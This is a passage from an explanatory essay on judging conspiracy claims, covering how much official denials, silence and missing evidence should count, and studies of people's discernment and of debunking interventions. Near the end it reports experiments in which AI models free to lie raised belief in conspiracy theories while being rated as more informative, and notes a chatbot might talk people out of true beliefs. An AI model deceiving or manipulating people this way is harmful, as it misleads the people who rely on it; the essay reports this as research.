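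This policy will sometimes set the prior too low, because a real conspiracy can be the first of its kind that anybody has heard of. In 1960 few people outside the CIA had any reason to think its officers were giving people LSD without their knowledge. A reasonable person who heard that accusation would have started with a very low prior and needed something like the seven boxes of financial records to overcome it.

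## When an official denial is evidence, and of what

Suppose a newspaper, citing unnamed sources, accuses a large American company of fraud, and the company replies that the story is false. A reader could start with Dyck and colleagues' estimate that 10 per cent of large American companies commit securities fraud in an average year. How far the denial should move the reader from that figure depends on how often guilty and innocent companies would each deny such a story.

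Suppose, for illustration, that 100 of 1,000 accused companies are guilty, and that 95 per cent of guilty companies and 99 per cent of innocent ones deny the accusation. Then 95 guilty companies and 891 innocent ones deny it. Of the 986 companies that deny it, 9.6 per cent are guilty, barely less than the 10 per cent among all the accused. Of the 14 that do not deny it, 5 are guilty, or 36 per cent. A failure to deny would therefore be strong evidence of guilt, but it seldom happens.

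The next table starts from 10 per cent each time. The shares of guilty and innocent parties are again illustrative.

| Reply | Guilty who give it | Innocent who give it | Likelihood ratio | Probability of guilt after the reply | Probability of guilt without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A bare denial, where almost everyone denies | 95% | 99% | 0.96 | 9.6% | 36% |
| A specific denial, with records opened to outsiders | 20% | 70% | 0.29 | 3% | 23% |
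| A denial from a body that usually ignores baseless stories | 60% | 30% | 2 | 18% | 6% |

Few guilty companies would risk opening their records, so a company that does is probably innocent. The last row fits the old newspaper joke that people should believe nothing until somebody has officially denied it. If an organisation answers only the stories that worry it, and true stories worry it more, a denial makes the accusation more likely to be true, though it is still probably false.

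### "They would say that" and "why won't they deny it?"

In every row, one outcome raises the probability of guilt and the other lowers it. This follows from the rules of probability, because the starting figure has to equal the average of the two possible results, weighted by how likely each one is:

P(guilty) = P(denial) × P(guilty | denial) + P(no denial) × P(guilty | no denial)

In the bare-denial example, the reader's estimates with and without a denial, weighted by the probability of each outcome, average to the estimate before the reply: 0.986 × 0.096 + 0.014 × 0.357 = 0.10. A denial and its absence can't both count in favour of the same claim, because if the estimate would rise whichever way the company replied, it should have been higher before the reply.

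In 1963 a lawyer told Mandy Rice-Davies, a witness in a British political scandal, that Lord Astor denied having an affair with her. She answered, "Well, he would, wouldn't he?" This is a good reason to ignore a denial, but not to think the man guilty, because he would have denied it either way. Guilty politicians may have an extra motive to deny a scandal. EGAP's *How politicians' claims of "fake news" undermine political accountability*, a briefing from a network of governance researchers, describes how calling a true scandal fake news can rally a politician's supporters. That makes a politician's denial less informative, but it doesn't make it an admission of guilt.

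"Why won't they deny it?" is a fair question only if innocent people usually deny that kind of story. As the first row of the table shows, someone can reasonably ask it about a silent minister and still give little weight to a denial. It is a mistake to treat the minister's silence as suspicious and then treat a later denial as a sign that the minister is rattled.

### Making a false denial expensive

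A denial is informative when it would be harder for a guilty party to give than for an innocent one. Details help if other people can check them. "Our finance director was in Oslo that day, and here is the hotel bill" is riskier for a liar than "we take these matters seriously." An oath helps if courts punish perjury in practice. Access for outsiders helps most, provided the accused cannot choose what those outsiders see.

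The American tobacco industry's denials had few of these features. In December 1953, after studies had linked smoking to lung cancer, the heads of the main companies met at a New York hotel to plan a joint response. The next month they published a statement in more than 400 newspapers: "We believe the products we make are not injurious to health." To show that a statement of belief is a lie, someone has to prove what the speaker believed. In April 1994, seven chief executives likewise told Congress under oath that they believed nicotine was not addictive. Leaked papers soon showed that the top lawyer at one of their companies, Brown & Williamson, had privately called it "an addictive drug" in 1963. The Justice Department investigated the executives for perjury but brought no charges. In 2006 a federal judge ruled that the companies had conspired for decades to deceive the public.

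The US surgeon general had already concluded in 1988 that nicotine was addictive, and that was much better evidence than a denial from the executives selling it. The leaked papers were needed only for the separate accusation that the companies had known this and hidden it, which outsiders could not check on their own.

A denial from a government with a motive and a secret weapons programme can still be true. In 1952 China, North Korea and the Soviet Union accused the United States of dropping infected insects during the Korean War. The accusation was somewhat plausible because the Americans were developing germ weapons and had secretly protected Japanese scientists who had tested such weapons on prisoners. The United States denied it and asked for a Red Cross investigation, which the Soviet Union vetoed at the United Nations. In 1998 researchers published Soviet documents from 1953 that described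 the accusations as fictitious and explained how officials had faked contaminated sites. The documents are handwritten copies and a few historians still dispute them, but they fit the American denial. Even in 1952, the request for an investigation was reasonable evidence that the denial was true, though weaker than an actual investigation, since the Americans may have expected a refusal.

People tend to overestimate how much a bad track record should count against a denial. If an agency has often denied true stories, a reader should assume that it would deny this one whether or not it was true. The likelihood ratio is then close to 1, and the denial is worthless as evidence. The denial is evidence of guilt only if the agency is more likely to deny true stories than false ones. A denial from an agency that always lied would show that the story was true, but real agencies deny false accusations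 too.

### Clapper's "dossiers" and Reagan's hostages

On 12 March 2013, three months before Snowden's leak, Senator Ron Wyden asked James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, whether the NSA collected "any type of data at all" on millions of Americans. According to CBS News' *Intel chief apologizes for "erroneous" answer on NSA data*, Clapper said "No" and then, when Wyden pressed him, "Not wittingly." The NSA was collecting Americans' telephone records in bulk at the time.

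Wyden had worded the question broadly because an earlier denial was narrower. Clapper (2013) quoted the exchange in a letter to the chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee. The NSA's director had called it "completely false" that the agency had millions of "dossiers" on people, and Wyden remarked that he did not really know what a dossier was in this context. An agency can store everyone's call records without keeping dossiers, so the director's denial was not evidence either way about whether the NSA collected telephone records.

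Clapper gave two explanations for his answer. He first told NBC that he had replied in the "most truthful, or least untruthful, manner" (Mediaite, *James Clapper Apologizes For NSA Testimony, Upgrades ‘Least Truthful’ Answer To ‘Erroneous’*). In his later letter of apology, he called the answer "clearly erroneous" and wrote that he had been thinking about the content of communications and had forgotten the telephone records. Wyden said he had sent Clapper the question a day ahead and afterwards offered him a chance to amend the answer (WKNO, 2013), which makes a simple slip harder to believe.

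Clapper's denial in March deserved little weight, whichever explanation for it is right. He was not free to confirm a classified programme at a public hearing, and he was unlikely to be punished for a false answer. Nobody prosecuted him, and he kept his job until 2017. By his own account, his staff admitted the error to Wyden's staff soon after the hearing, but the public learned of it only after the leak. An alert listener could have learned more from Wyden's question than from the answer, because Wyden sat on the committee that oversaw the NSA. He had access to its secrets and would have had less reason to ask if the true answer had been no.

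President Ronald Reagan's denial in the Iran-Contra affair was more emphatic. In *Address to the Nation on the Iran Arms and Contra Aid Controversy*, delivered on 13 November 1986, Reagan (1986) called it "utterly false" that the United States had shipped weapons to Iran as ransom for Americans held in Lebanon. He may well have meant it. He complained in his diary that day of the media's "ridiculous falsehoods", as State Department historians record in their notes to his *Address by President Reagan to the Nation*. A sincere denial is better evidence than a lie only if the speaker understands what happened.

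The most informative part of the speech was Reagan's admission that he had authorised the transfer of "small amounts of defensive weapons and spare parts" to Iran. A president who had sent no weapons would not have said this, so it confirmed that arms had gone there. Reagan still denied that they were traded for hostages, but reporters could check that against the dates of the shipments and releases. At a news conference on 19 November, Chris Wallace of NBC put it to him that an arms shipment had come shortly before each of three hostage releases (transcript in Reagan Library, 1986).

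Reagan then weakened his denial. By 6 December, in another Reagan Library (1986) transcript, he was saying only that it was "not my intent" to trade weapons for hostages. On 4 March 1987, after an official review, he told the country that his heart still told him his original denial was true, "but the facts and the evidence tell me it is not." A retreat from denying an act to denying the intent is itself evidence, because someone whose first denial was accurate would seldom need to retreat.

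A careful listener could also have noticed a gap in Reagan's November speech. Newspapers had reported that he had not informed Congress. He replied that the relevant committees "are being, and will be, fully informed", which left open whether anyone had informed them at the time. The White House used similar wording in October 2013, after reports that the NSA had tapped the German chancellor Angela Merkel's phone. Its spokesman said the United States was not monitoring her communications and would not do so, but did not say whether it had done so before.

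Comparing the denial with the accusation shows what the denial leaves out. A narrow denial can be true whether or not the broader accusation is. If an innocent government would have said "we never did it", a denial without the word "never" is some evidence for the accusation. But lawyers and officials also write cautiously out of habit, so this evidence is usually weak.

### Neither confirm nor deny

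In 1974 the CIA used a ship, the *Glomar Explorer*, to raise part of a sunken Soviet submarine, while claiming that the ship was there to mine the seabed. The journalist Harriet Phillippi later requested records of the agency's attempts to keep the story out of the press. The CIA replied that it could neither confirm nor deny that such records existed. In 1976 an appeals court accepted that an agency may answer this way if it can justify doing so, and American lawyers still call such an answer a Glomar response.

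An agency's non-committal reply is not evidence either way if the agency gives it equally often to true and false stories. But suppose the agency denies most false stories, and gives the non-committal reply to every true story and only a tenth of false ones. The likelihood ratio would then be 10, and the reply would raise the probability that a story is true from 10 per cent to about 53 per cent.

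In 1988 the US Supreme Court ruled in a case about Basic, a company that had repeatedly denied merger talks while holding them. The court accepted in a footnote that "no comment" might amount to an admission if companies truthfully denied false rumours and refused to comment only on true ones. Most companies do not seem to behave like that. Ahern and Sosyura's *Rumor Has It* examined 501 takeover rumours that newspapers reported between 2000 and 2011. Only a third led to a public bid within a year, yet the target companies denied just 4 per cent and declined to comment on 46 per cent. They must have left most of the false rumours undenied, so a refusal to comment was not an admission.

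A policy of not commenting is hard to maintain when a false story is damaging. In March 2017 the White House repeated a claim that GCHQ, the British agency that intercepts communications, had helped Barack Obama spy on Donald Trump. GCHQ does not usually comment on such stories, but it called this one "utterly ridiculous". The denial has held up, and that September the US Justice Department told a court that it had no records of the wiretaps Trump had alleged. But each such exception makes the next refusal to comment look more like an admission.

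An official reply that gives no information can still leave people with a difficult decision. In 1985 New Zealand, which had banned nuclear weapons from its ports, turned away the American destroyer USS *Buchanan* because the United States would not say whether it carried any. The refusal was not evidence either way about that ship, but American warships carried nuclear weapons often enough that New Zealand's government would not take the risk.

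### How often denials hold up

A systematic count of how often government denials prove true is hard to find. Wang and Huang (2021), in *When “Fake News” Becomes Real*, write that what governments deny "often turns out to be true eventually", but they study how citizens react when this happens, not how often it happens. Big Think introduces their work with the case of Li Wenliang, a doctor in Wuhan who warned colleagues about a new disease at the end of 2019. Officials reprimanded him for spreading rumours, and he signed a police document stating that his comments "were not factual". By early February 2020, at least 600 people in China had died of COVID-19, including Li, and the government later declared him a martyr. People remember such cases because the denial proved false. Stories that are accurately denied usually fade, so famous denials are a biased sample.

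The evidence about companies is better. *Responding to Activist Short Sellers* (Brendel and Ryans, 2021) covers 351 critical reports on US-listed companies, all by investors who had bet that the share price would fall. About half the reports alleged fraud. The company denied the claims in 28 per cent of cases and made no response in 69 per cent. No company simply admitted that the claims were true. The table shows what happened later; case numbers are approximate, and a company could respond in more than one way.

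| Response | Cases | Later SEC enforcement over accounts or audits | Later removal from the stock exchange |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denial | 98 | 3% | 26% |
| Lawsuit or threat of one | 20 | 0% | 50% |
| Internal investigation | 14 | 29% | 50% |
| No response | 242 | 7% | 24% |

(In their text, Brendel and Ryans treat the 3 per cent as the share of punished companies that had denied the claims. But the outcomes in each row of their data add up to 100 per cent, so it must be the share of denying companies that the SEC later punished.)

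If SEC enforcement is the test of guilt, these figures imply that a denial has a likelihood ratio of about one half, which would lower a 10 per cent probability of guilt to about 5 per cent. But the estimate depends on about three companies that denied the claims and later faced enforcement, and three more would bring the ratio to about 1. Removal from the exchange was about as common after a denial as after silence. Neither outcome measures guilt well, since the SEC misses many frauds and an exchange can remove a company for other reasons.

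A company's silence often means only that the story did it little harm. Most companies said nothing about the reports. They responded to 52 per cent of the reports followed by the worst falls in share price, and to 24 per cent of the rest.

Companies that announced an internal investigation were about four times as likely as the average company in the sample to face SEC enforcement. Brendel and Ryans explain that outside lawyers run these investigations and that legal privilege lets the company keep the findings secret. Directors also tend to order one only when an accusation is credible enough to worry them. So an investigation should reassure a reader only if outsiders can see the results.

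A denial can also be partly right. In August 2019 the financial investigator Harry Markopolos published a report accusing General Electric of accounting fraud. The company rebutted the report and its share price recovered. But the SEC later found violations related to issues in the report, and General Electric agreed in December 2020 to pay $200 million. A researcher would have to decide which of Markopolos's claims mattered before counting that denial as true or false.

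China seems a better place to count denials, because since 2007 its listed companies have had to respond publicly to important rumours. In *Rumor and Clarification*, Li, Walsh and colleagues matched 2,229 rumours with the companies' responses and classed about 85 per cent as false. But they identified the rumours from the companies' own announcements. Unless someone other than the companies established which rumours were false, the 85 per cent may be closer to how often companies deny rumours than to how often their denials are true.

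### When nothing turns up

Missing evidence works the same way as a denial. It counts against a claim only to the extent that evidence would probably have surfaced by now if the claim were true. That depends on who has looked, where they looked, and whether any traces would have survived. For example, after the CIA destroyed its MKUltra files in 1973, finding nothing in its main archive would have been very weak evidence against claims about the program.

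Iraq's denial that it had weapons of mass destruction was true, but few people had reason to trust it. Saddam Hussein's government had lied to inspectors about germ weapons until 1995. In December 2002 it gave the United Nations a declaration of about 12,000 pages stating that it had no banned weapons. Given the government's record, the declaration alone was almost no evidence that this was true. Even letting inspectors in was weak evidence, because Iraq did so under threat of invasion and might have done the same if it had had weapons to hide.

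The inspectors' failure to find stockpiles in Iraq was much better evidence than Iraq's denial that it had them. They carried out more than 700 inspections in under four months, some at sites that foreign intelligence agencies had suggested. Suppose an analyst had started out 90 per cent sure that the stockpiles existed and thought that the inspectors had a 70 per cent chance of finding them if they did. After the inspections, the analyst's odds should have fallen from 9 to 1 to 2.7 to 1, a probability of 73 per cent. The analyst could reasonably still have thought in March 2003 that Iraq probably had the weapons, but should have been less sure than before the inspections. After the invasion, American investigators concluded that Iraq had destroyed its stockpiles in 1991, although troops later found some old chemical shells.

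In January 2003 the US defence secretary, Donald Rumsfeld, said that the inspectors' failure to find new evidence could be evidence that Iraq was not cooperating. But he would surely have treated new evidence as proof that Iraq was hiding weapons. If so, finding none had to count at least slightly against the accusation, for the same reason that a denial and the lack of one cannot both support a claim.

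A missing record can be evidence of guilt if records are more likely to go missing when somebody is guilty. Archives lose files all the time, so a missing folder is usually weak evidence. The 18½-minute gap in a White House tape from June 1972 was stronger evidence. Richard Nixon's secretary said she might have erased about five minutes by accident while answering the telephone, but experts who examined the tape found at least five separate erasures, which are much easier to explain if somebody wiped it on purpose.

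## How well people tell sound conspiracy claims from unsound ones

Most psychological surveys about conspiracy theories ask only about theories that the researchers consider false, such as a faked moon landing. A person who rejects all of them gets a perfect score, whether they weighed the evidence carefully or reject every accusation against powerful people, including the true ones. To distinguish the two, researchers have to include some real conspiracies and measure discernment, the ability to rate well-supported claims as more credible than unsupported ones.

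### Discernment and suspicion

Signal detection theory, which grew out of work on radar, separates discernment from a general tendency to believe or disbelieve. A radar operator who reports an aircraft at every flicker will never miss one but will raise many false alarms. Suppose four people judge 20 accusations, ten sound and ten unsound.

| Person | Sound claims believed | Unsound claims believed | Total believed | Correct judgements |
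|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 8 | 2 | 10 | 16 |
| Sam | 5 | 5 | 10 | 10 |
| Tess | 1 | 1 | 2 | 10 |
| Victor | 9 | 9 | 18 | 10 |

Ruth and Sam believe the same number of claims, but Ruth is right about 16 of the 20, while Sam does no better than chance. Tess and Victor are no better than Sam at telling sound claims from unsound ones, and differ from him only in how readily they believe claims. Yet Tess would score best, ahead of Ruth, on a survey that listed only the ten unsound claims.

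Let *h* be the share of sound claims a person believes (the hit rate) and *a* the share of unsound ones (the false-alarm rate). Two standard measures are

discernment = *z*(*h*) − *z*(*a*)

lean = ½[*z*(*h*) + *z*(*a*)]

where *z* turns a share into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. Ruth's discernment is 1.68 and everyone else's is zero. Victor's lean is 1.28, Tess's is −1.28, and Ruth and Sam have none.

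Dividing *h* by *a* gives a likelihood ratio. Ruth is four times as likely to believe a sound claim as an unsound one, so if she believes a new accusation of the same kind, the odds that it is sound should rise fourfold. The other three people's opinions provide no evidence.

### Less suspicious people judge better but miss more

Tagand, Muller and colleagues (2026), in *To Believe or Not to Believe in Conspiracy Claims?*, used signal detection theory to study conspiracy mentality, a person's general readiness to believe that events are secretly controlled. They tested 331 French-speaking adults from France, Switzerland and Belgium, then 576 English-speaking adults from the United States and Britain. Participants judged both warranted and unwarranted conspiracy claims. Those low in conspiracy mentality told the two apart more accurately than those high in it, but they also underestimated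 how common conspiracies are.

This combination can make a suspicious person's disbelief stronger evidence against a claim than an unsuspicious person's. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that an unsuspicious person believes 50 per cent of sound claims and 10 per cent of unsound ones, while a suspicious person believes 90 and 70 per cent. The unsuspicious person's belief is better evidence that a claim is sound, with a likelihood ratio of 5 compared with about 1.3 for the suspicious person's. But the unsuspicious person's disbelief has a ratio of 0.56, compared with 0.33 for the suspicious person's, and a lower ratio counts more heavily against the claim.

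Robson, Martire and colleagues (2026), in *Rejecting conspiracies doesn't necessarily mean that you're smart*, called a claim verified if documented evidence supported it and it had become part of the official record, and unverified if it lacked compelling evidence. In three studies, with 247, 663 and 343 participants, people rated 16 claims of each kind. The researchers measured discernment as roughly how often a person would rate a randomly chosen verified claim above a randomly chosen unverified one. The averages were 58, 61 and 63 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

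The average participant therefore did only a little better than chance. The result probably understates how well the public does, because Robson and colleagues deliberately recruited many people who had already endorsed fringe claims. People who believed more of the unverified claims also tended to believe more of the verified ones, with correlations between 0.51 and 0.70.

In the largest study, the researchers divided participants into one group that told sound claims from unsound ones well and two that did so poorly, one leaning towards belief and the other towards disbelief. They compared the groups on general knowledge, understanding of scientific evidence, and cognitive reflection, the last measured with puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer.

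| Group | People | General knowledge (out of 100) | Scientific reasoning (out of 11) | Cognitive reflection (out of 7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indiscriminate believers | 258 | 71 | 5.6 | 3.7 |
| Indiscriminate sceptics | 205 | 71 | 6.2 | 3.8 |
| Good discriminators | 200 | 78 | 7.7 | 4.8 |

The sceptics did not score significantly higher than the believers on any of the three tests. In the final study, of Americans only, they did better on two of the tests, but the gap disappeared once Robson and colleagues controlled for the sceptics' slightly better discernment. Rejecting conspiracy theories is therefore a poor sign of good reasoning unless the person also accepts the true ones.

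Conspiracy mentality was linked much more strongly to a general tendency to believe conspiracy claims than to difficulty telling sound claims from unsound ones. *Blinded by the Lies or Lifting the Blinds?* reports a similar pattern from large surveys in Germany and Britain, which asked about eight plausible and eight implausible theories. Conspiracy mentality mainly predicted how credible people found the theories overall. People who knew more about the news media, or who were more willing to consider evidence against their own views, were better at telling the plausible theories from the implausible ones.

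These results are weaker evidence of how well people judge unsettled claims than they seem. The verified claims concerned scandals that had already been exposed, so someone who had seen a documentary about one could mark it true from memory. Robson and colleagues acknowledge that their measure reflects beliefs formed over a lifetime, and general knowledge was among the best predictors of a high score. Many people who now recognise MKUltra as real might have dismissed it in 1970.

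Half of the claims in Robson and colleagues' studies were verified, but surely far fewer than half of all accusations are true. A person who is sensibly slow to believe accusations in daily life can therefore look too sceptical when tested on such a list.

### Plausible theories and invented countries

Weak reasoning may be linked to belief in implausible claims rather than to belief in conspiracies as such. *Of Tinfoil Hats and Thinking Caps* (Hattersley, Brown and colleagues, 2022) compared belief in implausible theories, such as a faked moon landing, with belief in more plausible ones, such as that Russia organised the attack on Sergei Skripal, a former spy poisoned in England in 2018. Only belief in the implausible theories was linked to less reflective reasoning and to gathering less information before deciding in a separate task.

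Hattersley and colleagues suggest that implausible theories "overfit", meaning that they explain the odd details of one event but conflict with much else that people know. Poor reasoning may help believers tolerate the conflict. But the British government also backed the Skripal theory, so a person could believe it by trusting officials. A plausible theory that accused the British government might have attracted different people.

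Invented conspiracies avoid that problem, and nobody can know from memory whether they are true. Frenken, Reusch and Imhoff (2024), in *Just Because It's a Conspiracy Theory*, ran two studies of this kind with 563 people in total. For one study, they asked a separate group to rate made-up theories, then kept three that the group found plausible and three that it found implausible. Participants with weaker reasoning skills were more likely to believe the implausible theories, but not the plausible ones.

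Popular opinion is a questionable way to sort sound conspiracy theories from unsound ones. People rated it plausible that a shadowy organisation with unclear goals was using AI to swing elections, but implausible that the government of a fictional country, Lumaria, had staged a terrorist attack on a train station to frighten voters. Real governments have staged attacks, as in 1939, when SS men faked a Polish raid on a German radio station to help justify the invasion of Poland.

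The other study more closely resembles following a real accusation. Participants read about an event and several possible explanations, one of them a conspiracy. Over three rounds, Frenken and colleagues gave some people evidence for the conspiracy and others evidence for an innocent explanation. *Are conspiracy beliefs a sign of flawed cognition?* reports that when the evidence pointed away from the conspiracy, people who described themselves as less rational thinkers, or who were more impressed by profound-sounding nonsense, were more likely to believe in it. When the evidence supported the conspiracy, neither trait predicted belief.

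The researchers chose the evidence at random, so the difference can't be due to the story itself. It suggests that the common mistake is giving too little weight to evidence against a conspiracy, which is a different fault from suspecting one in the first place. But real investigators sometimes have reason to suspect that a document is forged, while participants were reading about an invented country and had little reason to doubt the evidence.

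### Conspiracy theories are what other people believe

People who try to be wary of conspiracy theories may not apply that wariness to their own beliefs. UIC's *Americans are bad at recognizing conspiracy theories when they believe they’re true* describes two studies by the psychologist JP Prims, each with about 250 people. Participants read either summaries of news articles or short statements, some of which alleged a conspiracy. They said how true they thought each one was and whether it contained a conspiracy theory. The more they believed a conspiracy theory, the worse they were at recognising it as one. People who answered quickly also made more mistakes.

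In the second study, Prims began by defining a conspiracy theory for half of the participants as the idea that powerful people are secretly working together at others' expense. These participants recognised more of the conspiracy theories, but recognising one did not make them believe it less. That is reasonable if they were using the term neutrally, in keeping with the definition. Prims had started the research after noticing their own belief in a conspiracy theory, that oil and gas companies hide information about climate change.

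The finding is awkward for generalists, who distrust conspiracy theories as a class. If they apply the label only to theories they already disbelieve, this distrust will never help them correct a mistake.

### When one scandal makes another accusation more likely

In May 2013 the Obama administration faced several scandals at once. A tax office in Cincinnati had singled out conservative groups for extra scrutiny, the Justice Department had obtained journalists' phone records, and critics accused officials of hiding information about a deadly attack on Americans in Benghazi, Libya. Einstein and Glick (2013), in *Scandals, Conspiracies and the Vicious Cycle of Cynicism*, used these events to test whether scandals make people believe unrelated conspiracy theories.

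Einstein and Glick had run an experiment in January, a quieter month, and repeated it in May with new participants. It concerned an accusation by Jack Welch, a former head of General Electric, that the Bureau of Labor Statistics had manipulated unemployment figures for political reasons. Some participants read an article containing the accusation and a rebuttal, then said whether the bureau always calculated its figures as accurately as possible or manipulated them politically. Einstein and Glick report that belief in manipulation "skyrocketed" in May, and they think the scandals had reduced trust in government.

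The researchers could randomly assign who read the article, but not who lived through the scandals. Other changes between January and May, or differences between the two groups of online volunteers, could also have affected the answers. Party loyalty is a less likely explanation, because the typical volunteer was more liberal than the average American and the accusation was against a Democratic administration.

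Whether the participants were being reasonable depends on how much the tax office and the statistics bureau had in common. Suppose that a government is equally likely to be careless, with a 10 per cent chance of political manipulation at any given agency, or clean, with a 1 per cent chance. The probability that the statistics bureau is manipulating its figures is then 5.5 per cent. Proof of manipulation at the tax office makes it ten times as likely that the government is careless as that it is clean. The probability for the statistics bureau rises to

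(10/11 × 0.10) + (1/11 × 0.01) ≈ 0.092

or about 9 per cent. Some increase is therefore justified, but the accusation is still very probably false.

Even that increase would be too large if the agencies had little in common besides the president they served under. Tax officials in Cincinnati can single out groups on their own, while faking national unemployment figures would require the cooperation of statisticians at another agency. The scandal should also change people's beliefs less if they already had a good idea of how honest the government was.

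By August, Einstein and Glick note, there was evidence that the tax office had targeted liberal groups as well. That weakened the accusation of political bias, so a reasonable person who had become more suspicious of the unemployment figures because of the accusation would have become less suspicious again.

People may also believe accusations against the other side more readily. Gawronski, Ng and colleagues (2026), in *Susceptibility to misinformation as a signal detection problem*, treat this as a third factor, separate from discernment and from a general tendency to believe or doubt claims. Becoming more suspicious of every government agency after a scandal may be sensible, but someone who becomes more suspicious only of agencies run by the other party needs a reason to think that party is worse.

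### Do interventions improve judgement or only spread doubt?

Attempts to reduce belief in conspiracy theories have a small effect on average. *Data from 28,000 people reveals which conspiracy debunking strategies tend to work* (Dolan, 2026) describes a meta-analysis by the psychologist Lukasz Stasielowicz, who combined 273 results from 56 samples with 27,996 participants. The average reduction in belief was 0.16 standard deviations. If beliefs follow a bell curve, the average person who received an intervention would have weaker conspiracy beliefs than about 56 per cent of people who did not, compared with 50 per cent if interventions had no effect.

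The interventions' results varied a lot, and some seemed to strengthen belief. Checking the dates, numbers and quotations in a specific theory tended to work better than ridicule or general lessons in scepticism, and offering another explanation of the event helped. But most studies measured belief only immediately afterwards, and participants could often guess what the researchers wanted.

People can come to believe fewer conspiracy claims without getting better at judging them. Suppose a course in critical thinking leads Sam to believe three unsound claims instead of five. The course would look like a success in a study that covered only those claims. But if he also believes three sound claims instead of five, he is still no better than chance at telling the two kinds apart and has only become more like Tess. The better results for specific fact-checks are mildly reassuring, because evidence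 against one theory gives people no reason to doubt another that is well supported.

Researchers have tested this more directly with news. Inoculation teaches people about common manipulation tricks before they meet them, and critics worried it makes people distrust everything. Stafford, in *Helping people spot misinformation*, discusses a reanalysis of 33 inoculation studies with more than 37,000 participants. It found that inoculation helped people tell reliable news from unreliable news without making them more sceptical overall, contrary to an earlier reanalysis of eight studies. This is encouraging, but news items are usually easier to check than accusations of secret wrongdoing.

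### Conversations with AI

*Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024) reported experiments in which talking to an AI chatbot reduced conspiracy beliefs much more than most interventions do. Each participant described a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it. The chatbot, GPT-4 Turbo, summarised the theory in a sentence, and the participant rated it from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). The chatbot then tried to persuade some participants that their theory was wrong, in a three-round conversation lasting about eight minutes. The rest talked to it about something else, such as whether they preferred cats or dogs.

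In the original analysis, belief fell by 16.8 points more in the debunking group than in the comparison group in one study, and by 12.3 points more in another. In the first study, the effect was still present two months later. A professional fact-checker examined 128 of the chatbot's claims and rated 127 true and one misleading.

In 2026 *Science* published an expression of concern about the paper. Phelan, in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, explains that the researchers had inconsistently applied their rules for screening participants, and that a coding error had added extra rows to the public data. Costello and colleagues released corrected data in September, with 748 people in one study and 1,346 in the other, and still found a reduction of about 20 per cent. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan told Retraction Watch, in *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots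 help debunk conspiracy theories*, that he and his students had reproduced the results in two experiments of their own.

The chatbot had instructions to argue against whatever theory the participant named, so it might also have talked people out of true beliefs. About 1.2 per cent of participants named a real conspiracy, such as MKUltra. Their belief rose by 6.5 points relative to the comparison group, but the 95 per cent interval ran from a fall of 39 points to a rise of 52. With so few people, this result alone cannot rule out that the chatbot talked some of them out of a true belief. However, the change in belief differed significantly, in the statistical sense, between true and false theories, which is some evidence that the chatbot did more than make people doubt whichever theory they named.

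Semafor reports that the conversations did not reduce belief in another real plot either: Operation Northwoods, a 1962 proposal by American military leaders to stage terrorist attacks and blame Cuba. The Kennedy administration rejected it. When Semafor's reporter described the plan to the chatbot, it agreed that there was evidence for the plan but pointed out that no such killings had taken place. That answer is fair because it separates the proven plan from the unproven claim that somebody carried it out.

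The conversations also lowered belief in 15 other conspiracy theories, which the chatbot had not discussed, by about three points on average. Einstein and Glick found the reverse, but the same question applies here. Participants may have learned that a website misled them about one theory, which is a good reason to doubt its other stories, or they may have become less willing to believe accusations in general without getting better at judging them.

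Later experiments found that talking with a chatbot still reduces belief in conspiracy theories when the conversation is changed in many ways. *Just the facts* tested eight versions of the conversation on 1,297 people, and most versions reduced belief. Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, found that belief also fell when people thought the chatbot was human. Rand, in *AI dialogues reduce belief in antisemitic conspiracy theories and antisemitism*, describes a test with 1,224 Americans who believed an antisemitic theory. Hopkins, Costello and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogues on Democracy*, tested 1,802 Republicans who believed claims of fraud in the 2020 election. Belief fell in both groups. But these participants believed false theories, so the results cannot show whether people also became better at recognising true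 ones.

*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 3,996 Americans in which AI models argued for or against a conspiracy theory that the participant was unsure about. Models that were free to lie could raise belief substantially as well as lower it. People who heard the case for the conspiracy rated the AI as more informative than those who heard the case against it did.

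Telling the AI to use only accurate information made it far less effective at promoting conspiracies, and one model, GPT-5.2, almost always refused to promote them. A later correction could also undo the damage. People therefore have some protection when the AI is honest, but feeling that they have learned something is a poor guide to whether it was honest.

An honest AI can still mislead people about a new accusation, because it may not have the evidence either. *Purpose-built chatbot debunks conspiracy theories* (Uko, 2026) describes research in which chatbots countered conspiracy theories that were still emerging. This could prevent harm, since false claims that 5G masts spread the coronavirus led to arson attacks in 2020. But true theories are hardest to tell from false ones at this stage. In 2010, even a chatbot with access to the whole public record could not have proved that the NSA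 had put a back door in Dual_EC_DRBG. If it had talked a cryptographer out of a reasonable suspicion, that would have counted as a success in any study that only measured whether belief fell.

### Who decides which claims are sound?

In every study of discernment, researchers have to classify claims as sound or unsound using the evidence they have at the time. *Suspicious conspiracy theories* points out that calling a theory unwarranted can mean either that there is not yet enough evidence to believe it or that the evidence shows it to be false. The claim that the Earth is flat is unwarranted in both senses, but in 2012 the claim that the NSA was collecting Americans' phone records in bulk was unwarranted only in the first, weaker sense. Researchers who put both claims in one category treat an unproven claim as if it had been shown to be false.

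Suppose a study in 2012 had asked people to judge ten sound claims and ten supposedly unsound ones, and had counted the claim about NSA phone records as unsound. An NSA employee who judged all 20 correctly would have been given a false-alarm rate of 10 per cent, while someone who believed only the public record would have received a perfect score. Similarly, a questionnaire from April 2020 could have counted belief in a laboratory origin for COVID-19 as a mistake, a year before many scientists agreed that the question was open.

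Most of these errors are real conspiracies labeled as unsound claims. Researchers seldom have to relabel a documented conspiracy as unsound, but they do have to correct an "unsound" label when a secret comes out. The errors therefore tend to make suspicious people look less discerning than they are. The effect is probably small in most existing studies, because their unsound claims are usually as far-fetched as a faked moon landing. But this also makes the studies less useful, since few people need help judging such claims. Tests with harder claims would teach us more, though their labels would be less reliable.

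Researchers could instead ask people to estimate the probability that current accusations, such as those in open fraud investigations, are true, and score the estimates when the cases end. This would test people's judgement before there is proof, and nobody could answer from memory. But it would take years, and the scores would be fair only for accusations that were eventually settled correctly.
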